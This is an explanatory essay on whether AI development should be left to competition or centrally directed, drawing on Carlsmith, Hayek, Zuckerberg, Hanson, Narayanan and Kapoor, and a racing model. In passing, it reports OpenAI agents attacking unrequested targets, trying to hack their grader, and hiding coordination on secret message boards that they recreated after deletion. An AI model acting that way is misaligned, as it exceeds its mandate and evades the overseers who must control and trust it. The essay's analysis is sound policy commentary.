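# Competition or Central Direction in AI Risk Policy

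## What does it mean to trust competition, or central direction, with AI?

Governments, companies and campaigners disagree about whether many rivals should build advanced artificial intelligence freely or some authority should direct who builds it, how fast and under what checks. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should slow down. Days later, Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies can regulate themselves, as Reuters reported in *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

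Amodei and Johnson were partly arguing about different things. Amodei had not proposed a moratorium, and wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) reports that Johnson had already urged Congress to resist an "emergency moratorium". Johnson also called for independent auditors and more transparency from developers, while Amodei wanted outside evaluators working inside each company. Their positions on checks were therefore fairly close, but they disagreed over whether government should have a say in the pace of AI development.

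### The terms of the dispute

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Many stay on their developers' servers, where customers pay to use them. A developer can instead publish a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model, and the developer cannot take it back. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper *Global Times*, quoted JPMorgan's view that two Chinese open-weight models released that summer, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, came close to the American frontier.

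Misuse is harm people deliberately do with an AI system; Amodei names cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Misalignment means that the system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Amodei's example is a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. The two dangers call for different remedies, because restricting access to a model limits misuse by outsiders but does much less about misalignment. A model can pursue unintended aims even when only its developer uses it.

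Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field, though the US administration also uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. One possible route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Amodei thinks this has been speeding up progress since roughly the summer of 2026.

Recursive self-improvement matters to the dispute because it could turn a small lead in AI into one that nobody can close. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) set out the reasoning in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. While humans do the research, their abilities limit the pace. Once AI systems do it, the pace depends on how good the best available systems are at research, so whoever has the better systems also improves faster and the gap widens. A person who believes this might conclude that their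 own side has to automate AI research first, or equally that nobody should rush to do so.

### Controlling and letting go

The policy dispute rests on an older disagreement about what people can safely leave alone. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explored this disagreement in a series of essays, *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what humans do). In October 2024 Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now at Anthropic, condensed the series into a lecture at Stanford.

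Carlsmith uses the Chinese words yang and yin for controlling and letting go, though he warns that this usage isn't canonical. When you let go of something you care about, you rely on whatever else determines how it turns out. In AI policy, letting go means leaving the course of AI to many independent actors and to what emerges from their competition. Controlling means that a company, a government or a group of governments deliberately steers that course.

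In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, Carlsmith uses "deep atheism" for an outlook on which letting go of control looks reckless. He models it on Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to popularise the fear that misaligned AI could kill everyone. An ordinary, or "shallow", atheist thinks that there is no God. A deep atheist also distrusts nature, seeing nothing good underneath it, and distrusts bare intelligence, because agents do not come to share values merely by getting smarter. A chess engine, for example, does not develop concern for the weak as it gets better at chess. A deep atheist would expect aliens to agree with us about mathematics but not about morality.

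This mistrust leads to a desire for control through a claim about what happens by default. Carlsmith asks the audience to picture all the ways of arranging the matter in the lecture room. A few would be good, a few would be bad, and the vast majority would have no value either way, so if nobody steers, we should expect something worthless. Carlsmith calls this a hazy intuition and says the argument isn't airtight. It depends on what you count as good, since nearly every random arrangement will do if all you want is an absence of suffering. Evidence can also quickly overturn a starting guess of this kind, as it does with cars, which are common even though most arrangements of atoms are not cars.

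Carlsmith argues that competition selects for power, so a competitor who will sacrifice some goodness for more power is more likely to win. The deep atheist therefore agrees with believers in markets that competition isn't random, but isn't reassured by it. How much more likely such a competitor is to win is an empirical question. Carlsmith concedes in *When "yang" goes wrong* that we would need to know how uncompetitive the various kinds of goodness are, and how far AI systems smarter than humans would coordinate instead of fighting.

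If nature, intelligence and competition don't lead towards the good, some agent has to steer towards it. Agents with other values would steer somewhere else, so the reasoning tends towards wanting control for people who share your values and, at the extreme, for yourself. Carlsmith points out that this reasoning isn't limited to machines by its structure. The same worry about slightly different values would apply to your mother or your best friend if they had unlimited power to rearrange the universe. The familiar political version is that someone is going to control superintelligence, so it had better be us.

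This is the point at which Carlsmith gets worried, for several reasons.

- The imagined rogue AI (traditionally it wants paperclips) kills, steals and overthrows governments because doing so helps it get what it wants. Those acts would help an agent with lovely goals too. Somebody bent on filling the universe with happiness might also find a better use for the atoms in existing people.
- Whoever fixes the values of future AIs, or future people, does so without any special authority, and possibly by methods close to brainwashing.
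- Societies have long experience of would-be dictators and planned economies, and have learned to be suspicious of people who seek power even when they say that they want it for good ends.

Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander on the resulting bind: perfect coordination from above risks a Stalin, while freedom from all central authority leaves everyone stuck in destructive competition. Alexander comes down on the side of coordination. Carlsmith leaves open how much of a Stalin to risk against which threats, and looks for help in old liberal practices such as tolerance, property rights, and checks and balances. If your neighbour has a worthless hobby, you don't get to reorganise the neighbour's back garden. (Torture in the garden is another matter.)

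Carlsmith still supports some kinds of control, and the last essay in the series sets out to praise them so that readers do not over-correct. The lecture praises the eradication of smallpox and tells the story of Timothy Treadwell, an environmental activist who approached grizzly bears gently and was eaten by one. More recently, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) counted "capability restraint", the ability to hold back AI development when safety requires it, among the factors on which safe development depends, along with progress in safety research and the ability to evaluate risk.

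Less of this should carry over into policy than one might think. Carlsmith warns in the introduction to the series that concrete predictions matter more than philosophical mood, and that nobody needs deep atheism to object to AI killing everyone. Nielsen (2025), in *Notes on deep atheism*, suggests that personal tragedies and encounters with nature's brutality can shift a person's stance towards the universe, often at the level of emotion and instinct. If so, arguments about trust in general will move few people. It seems more productive to ask people what they would leave alone, what they would have controlled, and by whom.

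### Three questions and five positions

"Slow down" and "win the race" each combine three questions: how many actors build frontier models, who sets the limits, and how fast development goes. Answering one does not settle the others. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, for instance, Karpf (2026) fully shares Amodei's concern about a race to the bottom, in which each developer cuts safety because its rivals might, but disputes who should set the pace. Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf did not want the industry to police itself, though Johnson was content to let it.

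Five positions cover most of the ground.

| Position | How many build at the frontier? | Who sets the limits? | How fast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open development | As many as can, with the help of published weights | Mostly builders and users themselves, under ordinary law | As fast as builders can manage |
| Racing | Several companies at home; ideally no equals abroad | Companies at home, the government towards the rival state | Fast enough to stay ahead |
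| Single project | One | The government behind the project | Undecided: it could sprint or slow down |
| Coordinated pacing | Several, under common rules | Companies and governments together | Slower than they could go, without stopping |
| Global halt | Nobody, above an agreed level of capability | States, by agreement | No further, at least for now |

These approaches do not fall on a single scale from freedom to control. Racing is the clearest example, because it combines light regulation at home with strict control at the border. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) quotes the US administration's action plan, under which the private sector "must be unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". But politicians and officials also use the race to justify controls on exports and foreign investors. The idea of a race can also be stretched to cover other issues.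 According to Roll Call, Representative Brett Guthrie invoked China's speed at building railways in a hearing about broadband permits.

A single project and a global halt both need someone strong enough to stop everybody else from building superintelligence, though they are opposite answers to whether anyone should build it. Pacing and racing both keep several companies in business, though they look like opposites on speed, and Amodei wants to slow development while keeping export controls on China. The Chinese commentators whom Qi interviewed saw little difference between Amodei and Johnson, and thought both wanted to preserve the American lead. That reading is convenient for a Chinese state newspaper and leaves out Amodei's stated fears about misalignment, but it does identify something the two Americans share.

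Pacing AI development differs from halting it more than the word "slowdown" suggests. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. If the talks fail and China's leaders seem set on racing regardless, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. The same person can therefore support a halt, a negotiated slowdown and a reluctant race, depending on what another government does.

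Others would not build superintelligence at all. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that every other proposed plan either hands the world over to AI systems or looks at least as doomed as doing so. On this view, a temporary pause would be enough only if someone used the time to find a better plan.

### Sorting people by what they predict

Amadori and colleagues sort people into three "doctrines" by what they expect to happen, rather than by what they want done, as the five positions do. People who hold the dominance doctrine expect the first actor with superintelligence to gain enough military and economic superiority to neutralise everyone else's defences easily. Those who hold the extinction doctrine largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but they expect humans to lose control of it, probably resulting in extinction or permanent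 disempowerment. The replacement doctrine covers a looser group, who expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the economic and geopolitical order. Some of them are very hopeful, while others fear mass manipulation and extreme concentration of wealth.

Whether people trust competition or central direction with AI depends mostly on whether they think AI will become overwhelmingly powerful and, if so, whether they think its operators can keep control of it.

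The doctrine of dominance corresponds only roughly to support for racing or a single project, extinction to support for pacing or a halt, and replacement to support for open development. A government that expects the winner to take everything, and fears that it will lose, has a strong reason to want a treaty. Someone who expects humans to lose control might still want one actor far ahead of the rest. Carlsmith reports that Yudkowsky has argued that saving humanity requires somebody to use AI to prevent everyone else from building AI that destroys the world. A person who expects nothing more dramatic than mass automation could favour open models, to keep power spread out, or strict rules for the few companies that dominate the market.

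Individuals don't stay within one doctrine either. In describing the dominance doctrine, Amadori and colleagues cite Amodei for the idea that a temporary lead might become a durable one. A year later, Amodei was asking for pacing, largely because he feared misaligned systems. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between doctrines are porous and that many experts hedge.

Sorting the positions by prediction helps show what each one assumes. Racing makes little sense to people who expect the winner to lose control of its AI, while a global halt looks like a huge sacrifice to those who expect AI to be an ordinary, if very large, economic change. The predictions are less useful for deciding who should set the limits. Amadori and colleagues note that even if the dominance doctrine is right, it isn't clear that a state that won the race could remain internally stable.

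## Why trust many competing developers?

People who would leave AI to many competing developers usually argue that a single authority would know too little, repeat its own mistakes, hold too much power, or have no right to decide what the future should value. They rarely argue that the developers are wise. Their arguments have held up well in other fields, but they depend on conditions that may or may not hold for AI: people must be able to survive and reverse mistakes, whoever causes harm must bear the consequences, and rivals must be close enough in strength to restrain one another.

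### Knowledge that nobody can collect

If a planner knew every resource in an economy, every technique and what everybody wanted, the planner could find the best plan by logic, moving resources until the rate at which one could replace another was the same in every use. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) objected that no planner ever knows all this.

1. Using resources well depends on knowledge of particular times and places, such as which machine is standing idle or whose skills are going to waste.
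2. That knowledge is scattered among many people and keeps changing. Statistics can't carry it to a central board, because compiling them means lumping together things whose differences matter.
3. Prices tell people what they need to know about conditions elsewhere, without telling them why those conditions changed.
4. Therefore the people on the spot should make the decisions, with prices to guide them.

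In Hayek's example, the price of tin rises because a mine closes or someone finds a new use for the metal. Users buy less tin, some switch to substitutes, and the users of those substitutes adjust in turn. Hardly any of them know what caused the change, and they don't need to. Hayek still considers this planning, but by many separate people.

Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge is a good one for letting people decide what to use AI for. No ministry could list all the uses that a hospital porter or a freight agent would find for a capable model. One of Hayek's examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty steamers. The argument is weaker when applied to which models are safe to build. Hayek conceded that suitably chosen experts may command the best scientific knowledge, though somebody has to choose the experts. Whether a model could help design a pathogen seems to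 depend more on scientific knowledge than on the kind of local knowledge the shipper uses.

Prices also reflect only the costs that somebody in the market pays. Tin users economise because scarce tin costs them money. If a model makes it cheaper to attack hospitals, the hospitals bear the cost and the model's price does not change. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares cars with social media. When a vehicle fails, people can usually trace the harm to the product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about what harm social media feeds do, and Narayanan and Kapoor think market forces were arguably not enough in that industry. They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. Even with cars, market pressure for safety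 took time to develop, because in the early decades people did not think safety was the manufacturer's responsibility.

Hayek's tin market had tens of thousands of people in it, but only a handful of companies can train a new frontier AI model, because the full cost is in the billions of dollars, according to the computer scientist Andy Konwinski in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026). This resembles the delegation of planning to organised industries, "or, in other words, monopoly", which Hayek called a halfway house between central planning and competition. He remarked that few people like it when they see it. Anyone who trusts competition on Hayek's grounds should therefore be a little uneasy about today's AI industry.

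### Mistakes that outsiders catch

Konwinski takes the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, and he doesn't want openness at all costs. But he objects to concentrating development because, in his words, "Safety is error correction." He argues that everyone who builds something new makes mistakes they can't see, and that people with other assumptions will find more of them if they are free to challenge the builders. Medicine and aviation improved in this way. Leaving development to a few closed companies shuts most of those people out, so he concludes that if AI might threaten the whole species, more researchers should be working at the frontier.

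One of Konwinski's examples is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Researchers complained, and Anthropic reversed the policy. The episode supports the argument, but it also shows that critics without a frontier model of their own can sometimes get a developer to change course. These critics needed to know about the policy and to be able to speak freely.

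*Multipolar AI is Underrated* (2025), an essay that invites applications for Foresight Institute grants, argues that a deceptive AI would fool a single project more easily, because one organisation would put less effort into attacking its own systems than many rivals and users would. The organisation's values might also become everyone's permanently, and it would be an obvious target for thieves and extortionists. Narayanan and Kapoor give a precedent from the 2000s, when so many computers ran Microsoft Windows that one worm could spread through all of them.

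However, having several developers protects against mistakes only if they don't all make the same ones. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta and a strong supporter of competition, says that companies in the industry copy each other's innovations within months. If they all train their models in much the same way, a flaw in the method will appear in every model. The number of companies therefore overstates the number of independent attempts.

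None of this helps with a mistake that leaves nobody to learn from it, either. After an air crash, investigators can study the wreckage and make the rest of the fleet safer. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, describes an intermediate case, the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The bomb's designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. The unexpected fallout caused many deaths, though the exact number is disputed, and exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation. The designers did learn that they were wrong, but only by setting off a bomb that harmed other people.

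Restrictions can be mistakes too. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2026 that people who set out to stop big changes have typically blocked them indefinitely, and gave nuclear energy as the classic example. A reader of Hanson's blog pointed out that when one region holds a technology back, it can see what it is missing from the regions that carry on, but a global pause on AI would leave nobody to compare with. A mistaken pause would therefore be hard to recognise, though governments could still end it, whereas nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

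### Power that checks power

Zuckerberg's own case rests on the claim that competitors restrain each other. In August 2026 he published Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word essay in which he calls balance of power "the foundation of safety". The steps of his argument follow.

1. People want incompatible things, so no single superintelligence could be benevolent towards all of them.
2. People and institutions with competing interests check one another, as they do in democracies and markets, provided that none of them is far stronger than the rest.
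3. If everyone had a superintelligent agent serving their own goals, nobody would be far stronger than the rest.
4. Therefore wide distribution is the safest course. The most dangerous is for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

He illustrates this with a lawyer. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court with a bad case, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. The example works partly because courts already exist, with judges, rules of evidence and a way to enforce verdicts. His second example, hacking, has no equivalent of a court. He writes that one person with superintelligent hacking tools could break into almost anything, but if everyone had them, defenders would find and repair the weaknesses. That depends on whether such tools help defenders more than attackers, and on how quickly organizations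 such as small hospitals can install the repairs.

When Zuckerberg turns to crime and terrorism, he stops relying on balance and says that defenders must always have more power and resources than the bad actors they keep in check. He wants AI companies to give the government partly trained versions of new models so that it can secure critical systems before release, and he supports continued export controls on chips. These proposals may be sensible, but they are a form of active steering, because somebody has to decide who counts as a defender and keep that side ahead.

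Zuckerberg admits that there are few precedents to go on for biological weapons. He wants companies to keep reducing the risk in their models and governments to control dangerous materials, and he would adjust the strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". Casey Newton, a technology journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, replied in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* (2026) that Zuckerberg never explains how to handle a harm that people can't correct as they go, such as an engineered pandemic. This seems to me the largest gap in the essay, because the first harmful example could be the catastrophe itself.

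Recursive self-improvement threatens the balance more directly, as Zuckerberg acknowledges. He says a system that worked on its own efficiency might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of computing power. Suppose that system runs on a share *s* of the world's computing power and gets *m* times as much intelligence from each unit as everyone else does. It outweighs all the others combined when *s* × *m* > 1 − *s*, or *s* > 1/(1 + *m*). If *m* is 100, about 1 per cent of the world's computing power would be enough.

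Zuckerberg offers two solutions. Several companies might reach self-improvement at around the same time, though he doubts that anyone can count on the resulting systems to be benevolent. Otherwise, Meta and like-minded companies must build enough computing capacity to keep up in self-improvement while devoting a large majority of it to people's own goals. By the arithmetic above, that majority protects people only if it also gains efficiency quickly. A lead of a few months could matter a great deal, and the balance would depend on how fast companies copy each other.

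Zuckerberg also expects competition to solve alignment. He argues that people won't trust an agent with sensitive tasks if it works against them, so developers must have solved the problem by the time billions of people use and scrutinise such agents. But users can judge only the behaviour they see. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were running inside the company, in what was meant to be an isolated test. According to Platformer, they coordinated on secret message boards and recreated the boards after OpenAI deleted them. Zuckerberg could fairly answer that this is the danger of keeping powerful models inside closed companies, but customers who were satisfied with OpenAI's products would still have had no way to see what the agents were doing.

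The message boards are also relevant to his hope that AI agents will check one another. A reader responding to a Carlsmith essay defended a similar hope, attributing it to Hanson. The reader argued that clever people could in principle band together against everyone else but don't, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a group, and that AIs might be equally divided. OpenAI's agents did band together, but they belonged to one company, so their behavior is weak evidence about agents that serve rival owners.

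### Is Meta a good guarantor?

Mike Masnick shares Zuckerberg's concern about concentrated power and agrees with nearly everything he says about open models. But in Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), he argues that Zuckerberg is the last person to trust with putting these ideas into practice. Masnick holds him more responsible than anyone for turning an open web into a closed store of data, and recalls that Facebook sued a company that built on top of its service. He also notes that Zuckerberg began warning about concentrated power at about the time Meta began losing the AI race.

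Motive matters here, even though a selfish argument can be sound, because the plan consists largely of things that Meta has to keep doing. Zuckerberg promised to "resume releasing some open source models", which implies that Meta had stopped. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that the company was publishing the weights of one model, Muse Glimmer, and would release a version of its foundational model, Muse Spark 1.2, within weeks. Meta's board also gained the power to approve the safety criteria for releases, though Zuckerberg acknowledges that he controls the company. Nothing in the essay obliges Meta to stay open if openness stops serving its interests.

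His requests to government also suit Meta. Newton lists faster approval of data centres, fewer restrictions on training data, and legal protection for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, often stronger one. Newton adds that Meta has set up four political action committees to fight state regulation of AI.

Jeremy Daly, a technology writer, rejects the choice between control by an elite and distribution by Meta. Governments could also require independent audits, make companies liable for harm, or regulate only the riskiest uses, all of which are compatible with many developers. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, went further in comments to Fortune (2026), calling Meta's path one of "human replacement and disempowerment" and asking governments to arrange a pause in favour of AI tools that people can control.

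### Who should choose the future's values?

Zuckerberg wants AI to serve the people alive now. Hanson asks why those people's values should bind whoever comes after them.

1. Human values have changed enormously, mostly through competition and social change and less through reasoning. They would go on changing without AI.
2. We are glad that the ancient Greeks did not fix our values for us.
3. AIs that learn from human culture and take over human roles are our descendants.
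4. Therefore we have no better claim to control the values of AIs than the Greeks had to control ours.

Hanson, who did AI research before he became an economist, defends the claim about descent in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023). He counts as "genes" whatever shapes the behaviour of later generations, and says that most human genes have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. He argues that developers are now passing on humour, friendship, law and markets to AIs, which will pass them on to the AIs they build. He compares fear of AI to banning people from leaving Earth in case those in space one day outnumber and kill those at home. No space people exist yet, and if they ever do, they will be our descendants. This argument is easier to accept for people in space than for AIs, because we already know roughly what people are like.

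Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, argues against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book predicts that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He reads them as claiming that training tells you little about what a mind will want once it is powerful, and that minds that are happy or value anything worthwhile are rare. He replies that this reasoning would condemn any descendants who change through training or selection, including human ones. When some people objected that AI might change faster, he answered that human culture also changes quickly, and that he didn't see why clock time should matter rather than the rate at which the creatures involved experience events. Clock time does matter to humans who would have to notice a problem and respond, because their thinking would not speed up to match.

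Carlsmith thinks the first half of Hanson's case needs more argument. An AI trained to fit into the human economy won't necessarily have values like ours. Hanson also expects law and social pressure to restrain AIs as they restrain people, but it is unclear why these restraints would work if AIs held most of the hard power. This part of Hanson's case depends on the same rough equality of strength as Zuckerberg's.

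Carlsmith's answer about the Greeks is more philosophical. Nearly everyone is glad that the process which created them did not favour somebody with different values. Beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad of this too, so our gladness proves little. A better test is whether the Greeks, after reflection, would be glad that they left our values alone. Perhaps Aristotle would agree that preventing the abolition of slavery would have been a mistake, once we had explained why slavery is wrong. But Hanson denies that reason drove most of the change in values since then, which suggests that the Greeks might be horrified even after reflection. In that case it is hard to see why we should follow their example.

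Carlsmith doesn't think this settles the matter. If human values would drift into something worthless to us, caring about the future seems to call for more control over future people, which he admits makes him uncomfortable. But he rejects Hanson's charge of brainwashing. If a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create one person, and you divert it to a button that will create another, he argues that you haven't brainwashed the first person, because that person never existed.

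Hanson's humility also has limits. In Info-Tech Research Group's *Robin Hanson*, an interview from about 2026, he says he doesn't place much weight on the future sharing all his cultural values. But he does want it to be large and full of beings who are about as content as most humans have been, or who find their lives about as meaningful. Whether AIs would be content, or feel anything, is a question of fact, and a mistake about it could be impossible to undo.

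### From argument to policy

Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology companies, argued that people should be left free to build AI. In June 2023, he published a 7,000-word attack on AI "doomers", as Gordon (2023) reported in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*. In October, he published a manifesto for what he called techno-optimism, citing Hayek's knowledge problem as an argument against central planning. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement with similar views, wanted faster technological progress and economic growth. When OpenAI's leaders fell out that November, e/acc supporters backed Sam Altman and growth, Unchained reported.

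By 2026 the case relied more on stagnation and on China. The a16z Show introduced a February interview with Andreessen by saying that productivity growth in 1880 was three times today's rate, and that regulation later held back nuclear power, faster cars and space travel while chips and software raced ahead. It added that Chinese open models were only months behind American ones. The contrast between software and nuclear power suggests that regulation contributed to the slowdown, but it can't show how much, or whether mistakes with AI would be survivable. Andreessen returned to regulation in a later post on X, but Coinlive describes the post as satire that exaggerates the arguments on both sides, so it is a poor guide to his current view.

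Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose most restrictions on who may have powerful AI, but they want governments to do much else. They distinguish non-proliferation, which limits how many people can obtain powerful AI, for instance by licensing developers or banning open weights, from resilience, which prepares society to absorb harm and recover from it. They think non-proliferation would fail because the knowledge is already widespread and costs keep falling, so governments would need ever harsher measures to enforce it. It would also, they argue, leave society dependent on a few models and on nobody stealing them. They prefer screening orders for dangerous biological materials, filtering malicious email and helping defenders find weaknesses in software.

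Their case depends on AI remaining a "normal" technology, comparable in importance to electricity or the internet but not beyond human control. They expect organisations to test systems in minor roles before trusting them with important ones, and to discard any that behave dangerously. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* gives the chatbot Grok as a counterexample. Its owners released an untested update to a very large audience, and it called itself "MechaHitler" and produced hours of abuse. After a brief suspension, millions of people went on asking it factual questions. OpenAI's agents are even harder to reconcile with this theory, because they attacked outsiders before anyone had given them an important role.

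Narayanan and Kapoor class catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They acknowledge that, if they are wrong, open releases and competition could make a superintelligence harder to control. They doubt that compromise will work, because measures against one danger can worsen another. They recommend promoting competition cautiously for now and being ready to change course, which depends on governments seeing the need in time.

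Some of their opponents accept part of this picture. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), a joint statement by both sides, writers who expect superintelligence soon agree that AI works mostly as a normal tool until strong artificial general intelligence arrives. The two sides still disagree about whether and when it will arrive, and what happens afterwards.

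In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) considered whether AI is normal. Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's view that AI will affect jobs slowly, but thought its unpredictable new abilities could justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position later that year in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They answer that government action becomes more extraordinary as it restricts people before any harm is clear, burdens companies for what others do with their products, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They regard voluntary testing before release as fairly mild. Their main practical objection to restriction is that it would gain only a few months at most, because open models trail the best closed ones by no more than that.

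Kapoor and Narayanan support this with the history of software security. Automated tools have long found vulnerabilities on a scale no human could match, and their makers gave them away. Defenders benefited most because they had better access to their own systems. For a while, though, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth either, and they say schools, hospitals and power grids are badly defended. They admit that American governments have done little of the work that resilience requires, such as passing laws, providing money and coordinating agencies. A few months' delay might be worthwhile if someone used it to do that work.

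Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, says openly that he wants to speed up only some technologies. He calls his approach "d/acc", where "acc" means acceleration and the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he was very uneasy about slowing technology down, citing the forced sterilisations that followed from fears of overpopulation. But he added, "and yet, the 21st century is different". Unchained quotes his complaint that too many plans to save the world give a few people "extreme and opaque power" in the hope that they will use it wisely. He would put the effort into technologies that protect people without giving anyone that power.

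*Multipolar AI is Underrated* gives the example of seL4, the core of a secure operating system. Each component can access only the memory it has explicit permission to use, and mathematicians can prove that this separation holds. An attacker who breaks into one component therefore doesn't gain access to the rest. Autonomous systems protected by seL4 withstood the attacks in a challenge run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

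Buterin has since moved towards more control. In January 2025, according to Bitcoinist, he wrote that superintelligence might be only five years away, and that people would have to hold back harmful technologies as well as speed up helpful ones. He called for powerful regulations even if they upset powerful people. In May 2026, in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), he discussed "sanctuary technology", systems that provide safety without taking away individual freedom. His approach fits the evidence on irreversible harm better than Andreessen's, but it needs someone to tell defensive technologies from dangerous ones. This is difficult when the same technology can be either, as with an AI that finds weaknesses in software, which can help defenders or attackers depending on who runs it first.

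## Why might competition make AI more dangerous?

Competing developers can push each other to take fewer precautions, though they can also catch each other's mistakes. If precautions take time and most of the reward goes to whoever finishes first, even developers who would take their time without rivals have a reason to skip some precautions.

How much AI developers neglect safety probably depends on how close the race is and how much they mind losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of this idea that is simple enough to work through by hand.

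### How much safety can the leader afford?

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

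Every team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's safe success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds somebody else winning safely. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Now suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and call the gap between the leader and the runner-up the lead. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can accept defeat. That is worth (1 − *e*) × *s* to it, because the leader's AI turns out safe with probability *s*. Or it can overtake, but to make up the gap it must cut its own safety below *s* − lead, and winning is then worth slightly less than that. Overtaking pays if

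*s* − lead > (1 − *e*) × *s*, which simplifies to *s* > lead / *e*.

The leader therefore takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the runner-up to overtake:

*s* = min(1, lead / *e*).

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With the same technology and the same lead of 0.2, the risk of disaster depends on *e*. If *e* = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. The runner-up gets nothing from a rival's success, so it gives up only when overtaking would mean taking no precautions. If *e* = 0.4, the leader's safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50 per cent. Accepting defeat is now worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the runner-up. To draw level, it would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, which would also give it an expected payoff of 0.3, so it gains nothing by trying. If *e* is 0.2 or less, the leader can take every precaution and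 still win.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that chance sets each team's capability, with every value in a given range equally likely. If the range runs from 0 to 1, *n* teams divide it into *n* + 1 gaps of equal average size. The lead is the gap between the top two teams, so it averages 1/(*n* + 1). It shrinks as teams are added because a larger field tends to have a stronger runner-up. At *e* = 1, the expected chance of disaster is therefore 1 − 1/(*n* + 1), or 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five.

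These numbers depend heavily on how much a team can gain by skimping on precautions, so they should not be read as forecasts. If capability ranges from 0 to 5, so that skill and resources matter much more than skimping, the chance of disaster with two bitter rivals drops from 67 per cent to 19 per cent.

### When knowing less is safer

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know less about the race. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

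| Enmity | Range of capability | Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorant teams are the safest in every row. A team that knows nothing has the same 1/*n* chance of winning as the others. Cutting safety a little improves that chance but adds danger in all the cases where the team would have won anyway. Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that AI developers were close to this position, because developers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies that now publish benchmark scores with each new model are much better informed.

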